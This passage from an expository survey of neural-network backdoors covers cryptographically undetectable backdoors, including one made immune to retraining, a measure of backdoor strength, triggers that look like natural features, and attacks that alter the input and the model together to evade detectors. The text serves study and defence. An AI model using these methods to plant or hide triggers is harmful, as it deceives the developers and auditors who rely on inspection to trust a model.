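The first result in the table is less favourable to such an investigator. Its backdoor uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that seeing examples of triggered inputs does not help someone without the key make new ones. If a test like SentiNet pastes a suspicious region onto other images, the region should therefore have no effect there. However, this backdoor is hidden only from someone who sees just the model's answers. An investigator who reads the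 weights may find the part of the network that checks signatures.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that anyone can rewrite a network so that it gives the same answers but does not change at all under further training by gradient descent. The rewritten network has one extra layer and is about the same size. An attacker can therefore protect a planted trigger against retraining. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoors in the second and third rows can survive further training. Those backdoors depend on the random numbers that set the first layer, which developers usually go on to train too.

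### Four differences from natural adversarial examples

A triggered input in these constructions counts as an adversarial example because of its effect, but Goldwasser and colleagues name four ways it differs from adversarial examples that arise naturally in training.

The backdoor can exist even if the honest training method always produces a robust model, meaning one without adversarial examples. Every input to the backdoored model then has an adversarial example, yet no efficient test can tell that model from the robust one. This is a serious obstacle to certifying that a delivered model is robust.

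Second, exploiting the backdoor requires the secret key, whereas anyone may be able to exploit a natural adversarial example. Third, the backdoor can be present even if the firm proves that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data, because the firm may have tampered only with the random numbers. To guard against this, the bank would have to supply those numbers itself or check how the firm generated them.

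The fourth difference is size. For inputs with *d* dimensions, the backdoor needs a change of about *d*^*ε*, where *ε* can be any small positive number, compared with about √*d* for natural adversarial examples. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. With *ε* at 0.1, the two sizes are

3,072^0.1 ≈ 2.2

√3,072 ≈ 55

so the backdoor's change is about 25 times smaller. Both figures ignore constant factors, which could make the real difference much larger or smaller.

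The size of an alteration is still poor evidence of its origin. The √*d* comes from a geometric argument that a random input very probably lies within about that distance of a boundary between classes. This is an upper limit, and actual adversarial perturbations can be much smaller. Those of Huang and colleagues change no colour value by more than 8/255, so their total length on a CIFAR-10 image is at most 1.7. The scales are not directly comparable, because the geometric argument does not use pixel values between 0 and 1, but 1.7 is far below the √*d* of 55 on any reasonable conversion.

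Goldwasser and colleagues also propose a defence that does not require detection. It averages the model's answers over noisy copies of the input, so two inputs much closer together than the size of the noise get nearly the same answer. The defence works against both small backdoor triggers and small adversarial perturbations, so it cannot show which it has removed. An attacker who knows the noise level can also use a larger trigger.

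### Backdoor strength

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, measure how much a secret key adds to what outsiders can do without it. They study collisions, which are pairs of different inputs that a model *M* maps to almost the same output. In a collision, unlike an ordinary adversarial example, a comparatively large change to the input has almost no effect on the output, so the output might stay the same when it should change.

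The model's creator has a secret vector *z* and can produce a collision for any input *x* by adding *z* to it. The backdoor strength is the ratio

strength = ( smallest ‖*M*(*x*′) − *M*(*x*)‖ that an efficient outsider can reach ) / ( largest ‖*M*(*x* + *z*) − *M*(*x*)‖ )

The outsider sees the whole model and may choose any pair of inputs, while the creator's figure is the largest gap between a pair's outputs over all inputs. If the outsider's best pair has outputs 0.1 apart and the creator's pairs never have outputs more than 0.001 apart, the strength is 0.1/0.001, or 100. A strength above 1 means the creator can produce pairs with closer outputs than any efficient outsider can.

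The main theorem covers feedforward networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer consists of random numbers from a normal distribution, reduces *n* input values to a smaller number *m*, and does not change during training.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between inputs too much. The distortion *β* is the ratio between the most and the least they can stretch a difference.
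- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, like the pixel values in an ordinary image file.

For any efficient way of training such networks, there is a backdoored version with two properties. No test can flag the backdoored models more often than the honest ones by a margin of more than about √(*m*/*n*), even with unlimited computing power. Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, the backdoor strength is also at least about

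2^(*n*/*m*) / ( √(*nm*) · *β* )

if we ignore constants and slowly growing factors. With 10,000 inputs reduced to 100, the margin is about 10 percentage points and the strength is about 10²⁷ divided by *β*. The distortion can be very large. In a ten-layer network whose units shrink negative values to a hundredth, *β* could reach 10²⁰, which would still leave a strength of about ten million.

The guarantee is much weaker for small networks. In a demonstration on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, Bogdanov and colleagues reduced 784 pixel values to 256. The margin is then about 57 percentage points, and the formula gives a strength below 0.02 even with no distortion. The theorem therefore guarantees practically nothing at that size, although the demonstration produced collisions.

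In a separate experiment, a single layer reduced 100 values to 10, 20 or 30. The creator's output distances were between 1.6 and 3.3 ten-billionths, while the best of three outsider methods reached between 0.03 and 0.13. The creator's distances were thus a few hundred million times smaller, a far larger advantage than the theorem guarantees. But the theorem no longer guarantees that a backdoor this strong is undetectable to someone with unlimited computing power, and an outsider might have a better method than the three in the table.

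The result limits what any inspection of the model, including its weights, can reveal. Even the best possible test is only slightly informative, and Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient test does almost as well. Planting the backdoor makes the sum of the squared weights in the first layer very slightly smaller on average. The clean-model test still works for someone who has obtained *z*, because adding *z* would very probably not produce an unusually close collision in an independently generated network. The theorem covers only collisions, not a corner patch that changes "dog" to "bird".

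### A backdoor as a secret advantage

Honest networks of this kind also contain close collisions, though nobody can find them efficiently. The presence of such a pair therefore does not distinguish a backdoored network from an honest one, and the weights barely distinguish them either. The important difference is that the creator of the backdoored network knows how to produce the pairs.

This suggests a third definition, besides those by effect and by cause, in which a model has a backdoor if its maker can manipulate it in a way that no outsider can efficiently match. Under this definition, Brown and colleagues' toaster sticker is not a backdoor, because anyone with the classifier could compute a similar one. If the maker published *z*, the advantage would disappear and so would the backdoor, although the model and its history would not have changed.

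The definitions can also disagree about the undetectable backdoors of 2022. Bogdanov and colleagues report that the cosine construction has a strength below 1. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The construction is still a backdoor by cause, since the firm tampered with the random numbers, but the key gives the firm no advantage in fooling the model. The second of the four differences is therefore weaker than it first appears, because outsiders can fool the model without the key, though they need it to use that particular alteration.

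Many ordinary backdoors may have the same weakness, since Sun and colleagues found alternative triggers that worked better than the planted ones. They measured attack success rate, so the strength formula does not apply directly, but an attacker has little secret advantage if anyone can find a trigger that works as well. A secret advantage can also have a harmless use, and Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a model's creator could use one to prove who trained the model, much as Adi and colleagues used their watermark.

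### Triggers and ordinary features

A trigger can be hard to identify even without cryptography. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues that, without assumptions about natural images or about the attack, nobody can distinguish a trigger from an ordinary feature of the data. The researchers pasted hats onto some of the cats in the ImageNet training set and left the labels correct. The trained classifier then tended to label other animals and objects as cats when they had a hat. But a dataset that nobody had tampered with might also contain many photographs of cats in hats.

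Natural backdoors are strong support for the same argument, though they don't prove that detection is impossible. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and earlier research found that deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10 classifiers. These examples show that anyone proposing a rule for removing triggers must also explain why it would keep natural features such as hats and antlers.

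The 2023 paper groups existing defences by the assumptions they rely on. Clustering relies on poisoned and clean images having separate activations, and Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small. Other defences rely on poisoned images not helping the model classify clean ones, or on common features of the clean data being enough for good accuracy. An attacker who knows which assumption a defence relies on can try to violate it.

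The researchers propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let *g*(*k*) be the average performance of models on examples with a given feature when *k* other examples with that feature are in the training data. The strength of the feature is the improvement from adding one more:

*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

If *p* training images carry the trigger and each model trains on a random share *α* of the data, the assumption is that

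*s*(trigger, *αp*) ≥ *δ* + *s*(other feature, *αp*)

for some positive *δ* and every other feature that appears in *p* images. They justify this by the success of the attack. A model that has seen no triggered images should rarely give the target label, while one that has seen all *p* usually does, so at some point between the two the performance must rise steeply.

If *δ* is large enough, and if a simple linear formula can predict how a model's performance depends on its training images, then the poisoned images are provably the unique solution to a certain optimisation problem. Solving that problem exactly is too slow, so the defence uses an approximate search, which the guarantee does not cover. Even this takes a lot of computation, with 100,000 models trained for each experiment.

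In eight experiments on CIFAR-10, new models classified at least 83 per cent of triggered images correctly after the defence removed the most suspicious images, compared with 11 to 83 per cent after activation clustering. The new defence lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An existing method, which assumes that poisoned images do not help with clean ones, did slightly better on triggered images in six experiments. It did worse in the other two, which used clean-label poisoning without adversarial perturbations, where that assumption is most doubtful.

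The new assumption failed at first in one experiment with 5 per cent of the data poisoned. Each model trained on half the data, which already contained so many triggered images that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero even though the backdoor worked almost perfectly. Training each model on 30 per cent of the data solved the problem. The justification guarantees a steep rise somewhere between zero and *p* triggered images, but not at *αp*, the number that the method examines.

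This work limits tests that search a training set for poisoned images with no assumption about how those images differ from unusual but legitimate ones. It does not limit the clean-model test when the investigator knows which data are clean. If a model trained on those data already answers "cat" when an image contains a hat, the response is natural, even if an attacker also tried to add it.

### A trigger drawn at random

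Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an investigator who has both a suspicious model and a suspicious input. They describe the situation as a game. The attacker chooses an original function *f* that sorts inputs into two classes. Chance then picks an input *t* as the trigger, and the attacker chooses a backdoored function *g* such that

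P[ *g*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*) ] ≤ *ε*, but *g*(*t*) ≠ *f*(*t*)

The two functions, *f* and *g*, agree on nearly all ordinary inputs and disagree on the trigger. The defender receives either *f* with a random ordinary input or *g* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

Defence is possible because the trigger is chosen at random. If attackers could pick the trigger, they could choose two functions that differ on one input and call either one the original, and nothing in the functions would show which was backdoored. The attacker must also commit to *f* before seeing the trigger. Otherwise, the attacker could produce the "backdoored" function by removing an existing backdoor from *f*. The random-label test uses similar logic, but the researcher fixes the trigger and chooses the label at random.

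With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of being right is

max( ½, 1 − Θ( VC · *ε* ) )

where VC is the VC dimension of the family of functions, the measure of flexibility that Manoj and Blum also used, and Θ hides a constant factor. The defender learns a new function from a small sample of the suspect function's answers on ordinary inputs, uses it to predict the answer on the suspicious input, and repeats this many times. If most predictions disagree with the suspect function, the defender reports a backdoor. This works because a small sample rarely includes any of the few inputs on which *f* and *g* differ, so the learned functions behave like the original.

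This resembles a clean-model test in which the comparison models come from the suspect model's own answers. It might help an investigator who has no trusted data or trusted model, but the guarantee requires a backdoor that almost never changes the model's answers on ordinary inputs. With the constants in the proof, 99 per cent confidence requires *ε* to be at most about 1/(1,500 · VC). The networks of Zhang and colleagues memorised random labels for 50,000 images, which suggests a VC dimension of at least that order. The backdoored model could then differ from the original on at most about one ordinary input in 75 million. In Salem and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the clean and backdoored models differed in accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, so they must have disagreed on at least one image in 250.

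An efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the family of functions. For some families, defence is easier than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and if ordinary inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to count the questions on an input's path. A change that affects very few inputs must be at the end of a long path, which random inputs seldom reach.

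Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do appreciably better than guessing in the worst case when the model can be any polynomial-size circuit. Such circuits can carry out any efficient computation on inputs of a fixed length. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell apart two scrambled programs with the same behaviour. If these assumptions hold, no efficient run-time detector, including feature squeezing and model mutation, can work for every possible model. The result does not show that these detectors fail on networks trained in the usual way, which may have more structure than a deliberately scrambled program.

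The game also does not test whether a defender can tell triggers from adversarial examples. Christiano and colleagues remark that adversarial examples can be seen as triggers, except that the attacker looks for a similar input instead of a model with similar outputs. But a defender who receives the original function always receives an ordinary random input with it. The theorems therefore do not guarantee that a successful defender would not mistake an adversarial example on a clean model for a backdoor.

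### Altering the input and the model together

In the game, the attacker changes only the model. Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, let the attacker change both the input and the model, and write the two changes as parts of one problem. For a set of target inputs, the attacker tries to achieve

min over *θ* of the average of min over *x* of ℓ( *f*(*x*; *θ*), *t* )

where *t* is the label the attacker wants. Each altered input *x* must stay within a distance *ε* of its original, and the altered parameters *θ* may change the model's answers to other inputs by at most *δ*. If *δ* is zero and there is one target input, this is an ordinary adversarial attack. If *ε* is zero, the attacker changes only the model. If both can change and every input receives the same alteration and target label, the result is a backdoor, and the trigger is a universal perturbation that the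 attacker optimises together with the model.

On this account, backdoors and adversarial examples differ in degree, because an attacker can change the input a little more and the model a little less, or the reverse. For a traffic-sign classifier, changing the input by only 5 per cent as much as a purely adversarial attack needed reduced the side effects on other inputs by more than 48 per cent, compared with an attack that changed only the model. Pang and colleagues also explain this trade-off mathematically, but only for two classes and a simplified boundary that is flat before the attack and part of a sphere afterwards.

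The trade-off is a problem for tests that examine only the input or only the model. On a 20-class version of ImageNet, Pang and colleagues increased the alteration from zero to 35 per cent of its purely adversarial size. One input test's detection rate rose from 17 to 53 per cent, and a model test's fell from 63 to 44 per cent. An attacker can look for a balance where neither test works very well. On CIFAR-10, with the alteration at 23 per cent, two input tests caught 29 and 43 per cent of the attacks and the model test caught 29 per cent.

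Adversarial retraining did not solve the problem either. On a data set of skin lesions, ordinary adversarial attacks on the retrained models succeeded less than 40 per cent of the time, even when each pixel could change by up to 0.03. The combined attack still succeeded close to 80 per cent of the time with changes of at most 0.001.

The clean-model test avoids this trade-off because it runs the same input on a different model. If an attack was optimised with Pang and colleagues' method, we should expect the changes to the input and the model to each account for part of its success, so the input can't be classified as only adversarial or only triggered.
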